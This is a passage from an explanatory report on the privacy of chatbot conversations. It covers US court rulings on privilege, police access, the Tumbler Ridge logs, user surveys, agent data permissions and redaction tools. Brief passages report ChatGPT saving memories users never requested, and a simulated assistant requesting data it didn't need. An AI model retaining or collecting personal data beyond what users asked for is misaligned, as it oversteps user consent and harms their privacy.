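*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and asks whether a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would also lose the privilege. Rakoff left open the possibility that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, the chatbot might have counted as the lawyer's agent, much as an accountant can when a lawyer needs help with a client's books. Clients can ask their lawyers for that instruction, but this doesn't help people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

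### Courts that protected the chats

People without lawyers have done better in court than Heppner did. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a lawsuit against her former employer. On the same day as the bench ruling against Heppner, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to give the employer access to her ChatGPT exchanges. The judge held that her questions reflected her own thinking about the case, and that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons".

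The results differ partly because the two protections are lost in different ways. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider. People normally lose work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and a chatbot's operator is not the opponent. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson of at least eight decisions from the first half of 2026, found that several later courts reasoned the same way.

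| Case | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* | Criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Plaintiff representing herself | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | Plaintiff representing himself | Protected, but he had to name any tool that received confidential files |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive* | Representative of a company in a lawsuit | Most chats protected under Texas's broader rule |
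| *Assini v. Hayward* | Defendant representing himself or herself | Court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |

Baker Donelson explains most of the pattern by whether users were representing themselves. *Tate Group* doesn't fit that explanation well, because companies generally can't represent themselves in court, and the judge in that case openly disagreed with Rakoff. The disagreement is therefore at least partly about the law, not just the facts.

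Even the more protective courts set limits. An expert witness had to produce the prompts she used in her analysis, because the other side is entitled to examine an expert's methods. In *Morgan*, the judge allowed the parties to put confidential evidence only into AI tools whose providers had agreed by contract not to train on it or disclose it, and to delete it on request. The judge acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap chatbots and may disadvantage people without lawyers.

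Trial courts made all of these decisions, and no appeal had been decided when Baker Donelson wrote, so no other court has to follow them. The decisions also concern only people preparing for a lawsuit. The woman's questions about her liver would not be work product in any of these courts, because she wasn't preparing for a lawsuit when she asked them.

### Police, warrants and phones

American police can try to get conversations from the operator or from the user's own devices. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law about email and similar services, investigators can often get account details such as a name or payment record with a subpoena, a demand that usually needs no judge's approval in advance. For the content of messages they normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant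 for content. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the Act lets a provider disclose messages voluntarily.

The Act may not cover chatbots, because Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people. If it doesn't, users would have to rely more on the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records. But in 2018 it refused to extend that rule to long-term records of a phone's location, which are no more revealing than a long chat history.

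Known disclosures of user data are rare. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). That was more than four times as many as a year earlier, but fewer than one account in ten million.

Those figures leave out chats that police find on a phone or laptop, as the FBI did with Heppner's. Deleting a chat from the operator's servers does not remove a screenshot or saved copy on the user's computer. In August 2026 *The Washington Post* reviewed public court records and found 12 cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. TechSpot says the true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

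One of the cases began when OpenAI itself contacted the FBI about a man in Florida who had repeatedly described to ChatGPT how he planned to harm his former girlfriend. The FBI passed the information to local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's report may have prevented serious violence, and few people would want confidentiality to have blocked the report.

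In a civil case from the same review, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over the effects of social media on his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one chat he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement and what would make him happy. Three of the companies settled, and his lawyers dropped the case against Meta. His lawyers said they were worried about putting him through a long trial and that the chats had made no difference to the outcome. The prospect of having such messages read out in court could still discourage other people from suing.

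### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since June 2025 that conversations with an AI should be protected like conversations with a lawyer or a doctor. Without a legal privilege, people who confide in a chatbot because they can't get professional help have less protection than people who can pay for it. Courts protect conversations with therapists because patients who fear disclosure might not speak openly, and this reasoning also applies to people who use a chatbot as they would a therapist.

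The law professor Ira Robbins argues the opposite in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quotes. Recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them, and a chatbot has no licence. Privileges also keep relevant evidence from courts, including evidence that could clear an innocent person, so judges interpret even existing ones narrowly.

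Robbins is right that a chatbot is not a professional, but that is a better reason to impose duties on operators than to deny users protection. A legislature could, for instance, grant a privilege only to conversations about health or legal problems on services whose operators accept strict limits on reading and reusing them. Deciding which chats qualify would be difficult. One conversation may include a recipe, a panic attack and a plan for revenge, and somebody would have to read it to separate the protected parts from the rest.

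A privilege would also help less often than people may expect. Patients who sue over damage to their mental health usually lose the therapist's privilege for records on that subject, because they have made their condition part of the case. The teenager who sued the social media companies would probably have had to disclose many of his chats even with a privilege. A privilege also wouldn't stop companies from using conversations for training or advertising, or prevent leaks. It would be simpler for Congress to state that police need a warrant for chatbot conversations, and for courts to order narrow searches before they order the disclosure of whole logs.

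Operators might also use a privilege to protect themselves. In the New York Times case, OpenAI invoked its users' privacy to resist handing over records that might also prove the case against it. Its argument about the limits of de-identification is still sound. But if a law gave operators control over the privilege, they could hide evidence of how their chatbots had behaved, so any privilege should belong to the user.

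### The Tumbler Ridge logs

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and she opened another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported her.

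Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), witnesses announced 30 more suits in September after OpenAI, as the province's premier described it, walked away from mediation.

OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret, but District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). American courts presume that the public can see the evidence they rely on, and OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to override that presumption. Newspapers and magazines had already published much of the material. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had asserted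 a privacy interest, and its government opposed secrecy. Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives.

She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, which leaves open whether it does. If other courts go further and rule that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users will lose its limits on voluntary disclosure as well as its warrant requirement.

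Ordinary users can infer little from the decision about their own chats, because the shooter was dead, what ChatGPT had said to her was central to the lawsuits, and some of it was already public. But the decision does show that chats can become public in full, under the user's name, when a lawsuit concerns the operator's conduct.

If a court in these lawsuits decides that OpenAI should have called the police, every operator will have a reason to watch users more closely and report them sooner, because failing to report a killer could cost it far more than reporting a harmless user. So few users plan killings that even very accurate software would mostly flag harmless people. In a hypothetical case where 100 of a billion users are planning a killing, software that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless users would flag 99 planners and about a million other people, who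 might have written a crime novel, made a dark joke or described an intrusive thought. Staff would then have to read all these users' chats to find the planners.

In this case, however, OpenAI had already found the account and thought it serious enough to ban. The dispute is about when an operator that has read something alarming should tell the police. OpenAI's published standard is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company has not said how often it makes such reports. Publishing the number of reports, and how many led police to a real threat, would help outsiders judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

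Therapists face the same choice under clearer rules. In California and many other states, a therapist whose patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person, even though therapy is otherwise confidential. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

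Altman's proposal that conversations with an AI have the confidentiality of therapy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's denial in court that it has a therapist's duty to warn. A legislature could grant the confidentiality and impose the duty, but users would then have to accept that the operator may read their most alarming messages and pass them on.

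## On what conditions do people accept the use of their conversations?

Judge Stein let the publishers have 20 million ChatGPT conversations partly because users had voluntarily shared them with OpenAI. But people who share information with one party rarely mean to make it available to everyone. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about her drinking has not agreed to tell her employer.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting where someone shared it. The theory describes a flow by five parts: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the conditions of transfer, such as confidentiality or consent. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), all five have to fit those norms. The table applies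 this test to two imagined flows of the woman's blood test results.

| Part | A flow that fits its setting | A flow that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The laboratory | The chatbot's operator |
| Recipient | Her doctor | A life insurer |
| Kind of information | Liver values | Liver values |
| Conditions of transfer | In confidence, for her treatment | Without her knowledge, to set her premium |

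The liver values are the same in both columns, so asking whether they are "private" doesn't settle whether sharing them is appropriate. The theory is easiest to apply in settings such as medicine, where the norms are old and fairly clear. A chatbot can stand in for a doctor, a search engine and a friend in one conversation, and there are no agreed norms for that. Researchers have therefore asked users what they would find appropriate.

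### Nine thousand pairs of ratings

In the largest experiment of this kind, Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. They rated how far they agreed that this use was appropriate and that it would concern them, each on a 100-point scale. Software assembled each scenario by choosing options at random for seven factors. One scenario might describe an American hospital receiving anonymised chats about health to assess mental health, and another a Chinese insurance company receiving all chats, with names included, to personalise advertising.

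| What varied | Options | Change in appropriateness | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Asked in advance, informed, or not informed | −4.2 points if not informed | +2.4 points if not informed |
| Identifiers | Removed or left in | −2.0 if left in | +2.3 if left in |
| Anonymisation | Anonymised or not | −1.4 if not | +1.1 if not (could be chance) |
| Recipient | Seven, including a hospital, an insurer and a big tech company | None detected | None detected |
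| Purpose | Eight, including AI training, advertising and fighting terrorism | None detected | None detected |
| Content | All chats, or only those on one of four subjects, such as health | None detected | None detected |
| Location | United States, European Union or China | None detected | None detected |

The effects that Tran and colleagues did find are small. In their model, sharing chats with a hospital to improve people's experience with AI scores 41.4 for appropriateness when all three safeguards are in place. That is below the neutral point of 50, so even then the average participant didn't find the sharing acceptable. Without the safeguards, the score falls to 33.8.

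Differences between people mattered at least as much as the safeguards. For each extra point of agreement with the statement "I have privacy concerns about my conversations with ChatGPT", participants rated the scenarios about 0.2 points less appropriate. Someone who answered 80 would rate them about 8 points lower than someone who answered 40, a difference slightly larger than the combined effect of all three safeguards.

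Participants in Tran and colleagues' study rated scenarios in which the company had merely informed them almost the same as those in which it had asked for consent (a difference of 0.4 points, well within chance). They minded not being told. The results therefore support informing people, but not the paper's emphasis on asking them. Perhaps people really do see little difference between a notice and a request, which would weaken the case for replacing opt-outs with opt-ins. But the scenarios said only that someone had "asked for consent", not that the participant had agreed or could have refused, so they are a poor test of whether a real choice matters to people.

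In the same survey, 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, while 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35.3% had discussed their personal finances. At least 29% must therefore have both considered chats sensitive and discussed their health in one. This resembles the privacy paradox, although people may also call their chats sensitive because they have discussed their health in them.

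### Does it really not matter who receives a chat?

Tran and colleagues infer that users care more about procedural safeguards than about whether the recipient is trustworthy. Other answers in their survey make this hard to believe, at least as far as the purpose of the use is concerned. When asked directly whether they would let their chat history be used to improve various services, participants averaged 47.7 out of 100 for search results but only 26.6 for making their social media posts more popular. That 21-point gap is five times the largest effect in the scenarios. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, too, far more people worried about advertisers buying insights from health chats than about the chats being used for training, though the wording of the scenarios explains some of the difference.

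The experiment was also less able to detect an effect of the recipient than of the safeguards. Each of the seven recipients appeared in only about a seventh of the scenarios, whereas identifiers had just two options, removed or left in. The 95% confidence interval for concern about an insurance company runs from 0.9 points lower to 3.4 points higher than for a hospital. This rules out a large average difference between the two, but the difference could still be bigger than the effect of leaving identifiers in.

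An average can also hide the effects that contextual integrity predicts. According to the theory, whether a recipient is acceptable depends on the purpose. People might accept a hospital using chats to assess mental health but object to it using them for advertising, and they might object to an insurer doing either. If some combinations of recipient and purpose raise ratings and others lower them, the average for "hospital" may hardly change. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate the effects of such combinations without a greater risk of false findings.

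Some participants probably didn't read closely either. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but they dropped the rule because the survey took noticeably longer and participants liked it less. Evidently some had been spending less than five seconds on five sentences. The recipient, its location and the purpose were all in the first sentence, while each safeguard had its own sentence, which may have made the safeguards easier to notice when skimming.

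The results for location also contain a mistake. Tran and colleagues print the same appropriateness figures for China and the European Union as for big tech companies and university computer scientists, down to the last decimal, so somebody presumably copied the wrong rows. The figures for concern look sound and show no clear effect of location. The evidence on anonymisation is also weaker than the results table suggests. The table gives a probability below 0.1% of seeing such a difference in appropriateness by chance, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 2%.

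Even a flawless version of this experiment would measure reactions to imagined sharing, in which participants had nothing to gain or lose. It would also treat the safeguards as certain to work. The scenarios stated as fact that conversations "were anonymized", but a real operator can only promise this. For users who understand that, the promise might make even less difference than the 1.4 points found here.

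### What people want a chatbot to remember

Besides being shared with outsiders, information can flow from one conversation to a later one through saved memory. In that case, the sender and recipient are the same, and only the setting changes.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about chatbot memory, using ChatGPT's as the main example. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students. Many misunderstood the feature. Some thought a chatbot forgot everything when they opened a new chat, which could lead them to tell it more than they otherwise would. Others thought their memories went straight into the model's training data. Several said they didn't know how it worked. Those with some technical background tended to describe a system that picks out and summarises details, which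 is closer to how it works.

Convenience was the main attraction. One participant liked not having to re-enter the same background for a large assignment. Another expected "a sense of closeness", as with someone who knows you, and the researchers say this companionship often outweighed worries about privacy. But participants also feared leaks of unpublished papers, source code and bank statements, and scams based on their habits. One rejected memory altogether because they wanted to keep every task independent.

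Most tried to get the convenience without the risk by choosing what to tell the chatbot. They were happy for it to remember their writing conventions, their code format or the key points of a textbook, but withheld identity and bank card numbers, unpublished research, political views and home addresses.

They also wanted far more control than they thought they had:

- **Inspecting:** They wanted to see every memory, which ones the chatbot had used in an answer, and what it had inferred about them, with some indication of how confident it was.
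- **Editing:** They wanted to approve a memory before the chatbot saved it, correct mistakes, and get a warning when new information was about to replace old.
- **Forgetting:** They wanted to delete single memories or set them to expire. One doubted that a memory deleted on the screen would also disappear from the company's database.
- **Separating:** They wanted to keep memories for different parts of their lives apart, and to switch memory off for a while, as in a browser's incognito window.

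This list probably overstates how much control people would use. The interviewers asked about an ideal memory at each stage, from creating a memory to updating it, which encourages people to ask for many things. One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Approving every memory would take effort, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues warn that more control can tire people out. They suspect that Western users would be more cautious than their participants but did not test this.

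The wish for separation is better supported, because people who looked at what ChatGPT had saved about them also expressed it. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects software development with AI, 14 participants reviewed their saved memories. Some thought ChatGPT should remember their projects but not their personal lives. One said, "I want it to feel like a machine." Others didn't mind as long as the memories led to helpful answers.

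A filter for sensitive subjects would not meet this wish. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that in January 2026, OpenAI's help page described ChatGPT as trained not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. ChatGPT could still save other details unprompted, such as a user's preference for work-life balance. That detail isn't sensitive in the usual sense and would be useful for planning a holiday, but the user might be dismayed if it shaped a draft job application.

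### Access to email, files and money

An agent needs much more than notes from earlier chats. To rebook a flight, it may have to search the user's email, open a passport scan and pay the airline. Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would give a chatbot access to four kinds of data, first in return for more personalised answers and then for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), with 50 as neutral.

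| Access to | For personalised answers | For the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| The user's device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Participants considered their chats more sensitive than the contents of their email, yet they were far more willing to let a chatbot use the chats. Contextual integrity can explain this, because the chatbot's operator already has the chats, whereas email comes from another setting and includes messages that other people wrote to the user.

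Tran and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that respondents "uniformly" refused. For the question about email for the subscription, the average answer was 24.7, with a standard deviation of 32.1. If everyone had answered 50 or lower, the standard deviation could have been at most 25, so at least 8% of participants must have leaned towards accepting. The researchers also added these questions after registering their study plan, which makes the results more exploratory than those of the scenarios.

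People are much more willing to share data for a particular task. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 American adults to train an imaginary assistant. According to *PrivacySIM*, the scenario was set in 2049. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share specific data with specific tools to carry out a request.

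| Task and tool | Always share | Yes, but ask next time | No, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: hospital booking | 54.0% | 33.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Work: calendar | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping: Amazon | 32.2% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Work: email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Finance: banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Travel: files in cloud storage | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |

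About four in five answers allowed sharing with the work email tool, but only about a quarter allowed it permanently. People gave permanent permission least often for travel files, which were always documents such as passport scans and visas. The setting of a request therefore makes a large difference, which does not appear in Tran and colleagues' averages. Because the tool, task and data all changed together, it is unclear which of them people reacted to.

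The participants may have shared data too readily because no real passport was at stake and their role was to help the assistant learn. But Wu and colleagues had asked them about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request data it didn't need, which it sometimes did. When participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. They were stricter with some other details, and withheld a social security number in 46% of the cases where the task required one.

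### Ten million Muse accounts

Meta launched Muse, an agent that can browse the web, send email and book travel, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people there had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). At first sight, these sign-ups contradict the refusals in Tran and colleagues' survey.

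The numbers are compatible, though, because a product can grow very fast even if most people don't want to use it. The two countries have roughly 300 million adults, so 10 million accounts equal about 3% of them. That is less than the 8% or more of Tran and colleagues' participants who leaned towards giving a chatbot their email for the subscription.

Setting up an account is also a much smaller step than connecting a mailbox. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch. On Meta's October earnings call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it every day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over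 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

Some of these people have clearly connected sensitive accounts. To make purchases, Muse uses Plaid, a service that links apps to customers' bank accounts. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Plaid had never seen such activity on any other service. Zuckerberg also listed connecting email and calendars among the popular uses, and took this as a sign that people trust Muse's security. He was speaking to investors, and did not say how many users had connected a bank account or a mailbox. People may also connect an account because a task requires it, whatever they think of the security.

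The offers differed too. Tran and colleagues offered "more personalized responses and insights", a vague benefit for open-ended access, and the subscription promised little more than new features. Muse offers to do specific tasks, such as buying shoes or answering an email. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal, since most of their participants agreed to share financial data for a task they could see. More than a year also passed between the survey and the launch, and opinions may have shifted as agents became familiar. Some people who refuse in a hypothetical survey probably accept in practice, which would explain part of the difference, but no study has followed the same people from survey to actual use.

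### What agent users allow

The best evidence on people who already use agents comes from software developers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and surveyed another 115. The developers were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access that fitted the task. They were more restrictive about sensitive data, administrator rights, destructive actions and anything outside what they had asked for. They could follow an agent's work through the changes it made, but were less sure what happened to their data. These findings are self-reported, and people who connect a bank account so that an agent can buy them shoes may well know less about the risks than developers do.

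The actions people allow an AI agent to take are also an unreliable guide to what they accept. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. In an experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of the actions that went too far had explicit human approval. "Yes, but ask me next time" was the most popular answer for most of the tools in Wu and colleagues' study, but an agent that followed it literally would constantly interrupt its user.

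Wu and colleagues propose software that learns from a person's past decisions about sharing data, and from those of similar people, and then decides for them. It predicted participants' choices correctly 85% of the time. But if someone had agreed to share data only because they were tired of being asked, the software would learn to share data they never wanted to share.

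## Can warnings, settings and redaction tools protect users?

People who don't want software to decide for them can try to protect themselves by changing settings to limit what the operator does with the messages it receives. They can also edit a message before sending it, with help from a warning or a redaction tool, which finds sensitive details in a text and removes or disguises them.

### What a setting can do

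Few people in the British survey had opted out of training, and opting out doesn't delete the stored message. The memory setting may matter more than people expect. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used the same 1,057 donated ChatGPT histories as Zaman and Garimella. For each saved memory, they searched the user's preceding message for a request such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for some typing errors. They found no such request for more than 95% of the memories. A search for key phrases misses some instructions, such as "from now on, answer in Portuguese", so the true share of unrequested memories is probably a little lower. They also report that ChatGPT turned passing mentions of symptoms into lasting notes about a diagnosis. Turning memory off should prevent this, but users then have to explain their background again in every new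 chat.

### One message, rewritten three ways

Suppose the woman with the raised liver values, here called Anna Cole, wants help with a letter and types, "I'm Anna Cole, 43. My ALT was 112 on 3 November. Write to Dr Khan at Elm Road Surgery and ask for a repeat test before my holiday on 20 December." ALT is a liver enzyme, and 112 is roughly three times the usual upper limit.

| Method | What she sends | What she loses |
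|---|---|---|
| Delete | "My ALT was high. Write to my doctor and ask for a repeat test before my holiday." | The letter has no names or dates, and the chatbot can't tell how high the result was |
| Replace | "I'm NAME1, AGE1. My ALT was RESULT1 on DATE1. Write to NAME2 at PLACE1 and ask for a repeat test before my holiday on DATE2." | A tool can put the details back into the letter, but the chatbot can't judge how urgent the test is or how much time is left |
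| Generalise | "I'm in my forties. My ALT was about three times the upper limit in early November. Write to my doctor and ask for a repeat test before my holiday in late December." | The chatbot can judge the urgency, but she has to add the names and exact dates herself |

Anna would do best to mix the methods. The chatbot doesn't need details that identify her, her doctor or his workplace, so she can replace those and leave the result and the dates alone. Every version still reveals that she is having her liver tested, because that is what the letter is about. The operator can also still connect the message to her account.

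### How a redaction tool works

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, describe a browser extension that does most of this work for ChatGPT users. With Anna's message, it would go through these steps:

1. When she stops typing, a language model compares her text with a list of 13 categories, including names, places, dates and health information, and the extension highlights whatever matches.
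2. Anna judges which of the highlighted details the letter needs.
3. For the details she selects, the extension offers either a placeholder such as NAME1 or a more general phrase.
4. She accepts the change, undoes it or leaves her text as it was, and then sends the message.
5. When the reply arrives, the extension looks up each placeholder in a list on her computer and puts the original detail back.

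Most of these steps can go wrong. In early tests, the extension replaced a person's full name but missed the same name written with a comma in the middle. It generalised "downtown Troy" to "State Park", which changed the meaning, and it replaced Kansas City with "major city in Midwest" on one attempt and "my city" on another. ChatGPT sometimes invented similar placeholders, which the extension couldn't fill in. ChatGPT also gave poorer answers about a table of data when placeholders had replaced much of its contents.

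A more basic problem is that a detector has to read the whole message to find what to hide. One version of Rescriber used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its detector, so Anna would have to send OpenAI her whole message to find out what to hide from it. Detection starts when she pauses, so a remote detector could receive a draft she decides not to send. It might still help if the detector had stricter terms than the chatbot, but she would also have to trust its provider to follow them. An extension from another company adds another party that can read her chats, and Urban VPN's extension copied its users' chats.

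The other version of Rescriber avoids this by using Llama3-8B, a model small enough to run on a recent Apple computer with at least 16 GB of memory. One participant in the study said he assumed the extension ran locally, and he couldn't have told from the screen that it didn't. For the interviews, the researchers had put the model on a rented Google server so that participants wouldn't need powerful computers.

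### How many details the tools miss

Zhou and colleagues used 240 texts to test both versions and Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool that relies on fixed patterns and simpler language software. Precision is the share of flagged details that were personal, and recall is the share of personal details that the tool found.

| Detector | Where it can run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescriber with GPT-4o | OpenAI's servers | 0.94 | 0.88 |
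| Rescriber with Llama3-8B | The user's computer | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Presidio | The user's computer | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Recall matters more here because a single missed surname can identify someone even if the tool removes every other detail. Suppose a message contains five personal details and the tool has the same independent chance of finding each. The GPT-4o version would find all five in 53% of such messages (0.88⁵), and the local version in 10% (0.63⁵). The local version, which kept the text on the user's device, was therefore much weaker, at least with the small models of 2024.

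Twelve ChatGPT users with privacy concerns then tried both versions on an invented task and a message of their own. They were satisfied with ChatGPT's reply in 84% of attempts. They removed or generalised an average of 8.0 details when GPT-4o was the detector and 4.1 when the local model was, but rated the two about equally. Zhou and colleagues take the similar ratings as a sign that small local models are good enough. The ratings could equally mean that people don't notice what a tool fails to flag. Twelve participants are also too few to rule out a moderate difference in the ratings.

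Local detectors have since improved. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Privacy Filter in April 2026 for anyone to run. OpenAI uses an adapted version on its own data and reports that the released version scored 96% on a standard test, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The filter covers eight categories, such as names, dates, account numbers and passwords, but has no category for health, and OpenAI says it is "not an anonymization tool". In OpenAI's own example, an email about a product launch, the filter masks the launch date, which anyone asking for a summary would want.

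The same filter did much worse on a harder test. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, most of them based on real ones such as government forms and company paperwork. Models gain points for redacting details that are sensitive in any setting and lose points for removing harmless text, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's filter scored 0.58. The best result, 0.71, came from large commercial models, which normally run on remote servers. The two tests use different scales, so the gap between 96% and 0.58 exaggerates the drop, but a user shouldn't expect 96% when she pastes in a tenancy agreement. Brynjólfsson and colleagues work for A10 Networks, which sells network security products.

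The researchers also asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. Participants removed 89.4% of the details that the researchers considered sensitive in any setting and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They removed 47.7% of the details whose sensitivity depends on the context. Some participants removed nearly all of these details and others removed hardly any, so no default setting could suit both groups.

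### Which details does the task need?

Most people would hesitate to remove a detail that might improve a chatbot's answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail could be removed without making the reply worse. They used 315 real messages to chatbots, each with at least three kinds of personal detail. They started with the most heavily redacted version of each message and restored details step by step until the reply was as good as the reply to the original. GPT-4o judged the quality after software had put the hidden details back into the reply.

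When GPT-5 wrote the replies, placeholders could replace 85.7% of the details and vaguer wording another 8.6%, while the remaining 5.7% had to stay unchanged. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. Better chatbots can therefore manage with less personal information, although a user might notice losses in reply quality that GPT-4o overlooked.

This procedure can't protect anyone directly, because the chatbot has to see the full message first to produce a reply to compare the others with. A practical tool would have to predict which details the chatbot needs. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to make this prediction, the models mostly kept more than necessary, often choosing a vaguer phrase where a placeholder would have been enough. This included GPT-5, which could do without most of the details but was poor at identifying which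 ones.

### Warnings at the moment of sending

Privacy tools can only help if people use them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (January 2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo tested whether a timely warning makes people do so. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and recruited ten computer science students at an American university. In two sessions a few days apart, the students summarised texts, sorted emails, searched contracts and drafted messages, using documents containing invented personal details. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about privacy.

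In the first session, students used the plain interface. In the second, a panel opened whenever a student tried to send a name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth or social security number. The panel listed each item and offered to replace it with a label or a fake value or, for addresses and birth dates, to make it more general. It also had shortcuts to the settings for training and memory. Students could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

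| Students who... | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced, faked or generalised details | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Left some details out by hand | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Used a training or memory setting | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Three of the eight people who used the panel's redaction options changed everything it flagged, and the other five chose case by case. They kept details they thought the chatbot needed. They also weighed how sensitive a detail was, whose it was and how much effort hiding it would take. Several stopped using fake names because the panel replaced every name in a document with the same one.

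The researchers had deliberately made the panel ignore health and financial details to see whether students would protect these themselves. Only one student tried. Four others noticed such details, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing. A note on the panel said that its list might be incomplete, but even the two students who praised the note didn't act on it. Settings can reassure people in the same way. One student opted out of training, turned off memory and then stopped redacting.

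In March the same team published *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), on what the same ten students had learned. The students answered questions about privacy at least a week before the first session and at least a week after the second. Beforehand, all ten said they could protect themselves by not sharing sensitive information, but only three mentioned masking individual details. Afterwards, all ten mentioned masking. Their ideas about what counts as sensitive, and why it matters, barely changed. The panel had a set of questions and answers on those subjects, but only two students opened it and one read part of it.

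The students had recently written in the earlier survey about the importance of protecting sensitive information, yet eight of them showed no sign of thinking about it while they worked in the first session. Knowing about a risk evidently isn't enough if nothing reminds people of it at the right moment.

The change in the second session is harder to interpret because the panel always came second, so practice may explain part of it, and no comparison group did two sessions without the panel. Ten computer science students working on invented documents can't show how most people would treat their own medical records. The panel also caught every detail of the six kinds it looked for because the researchers had planted them all, and real detectors are much less reliable. Three students at first thought the panel had already hidden the flagged details, a mistake that in real use would lead people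 to send them all unprotected.

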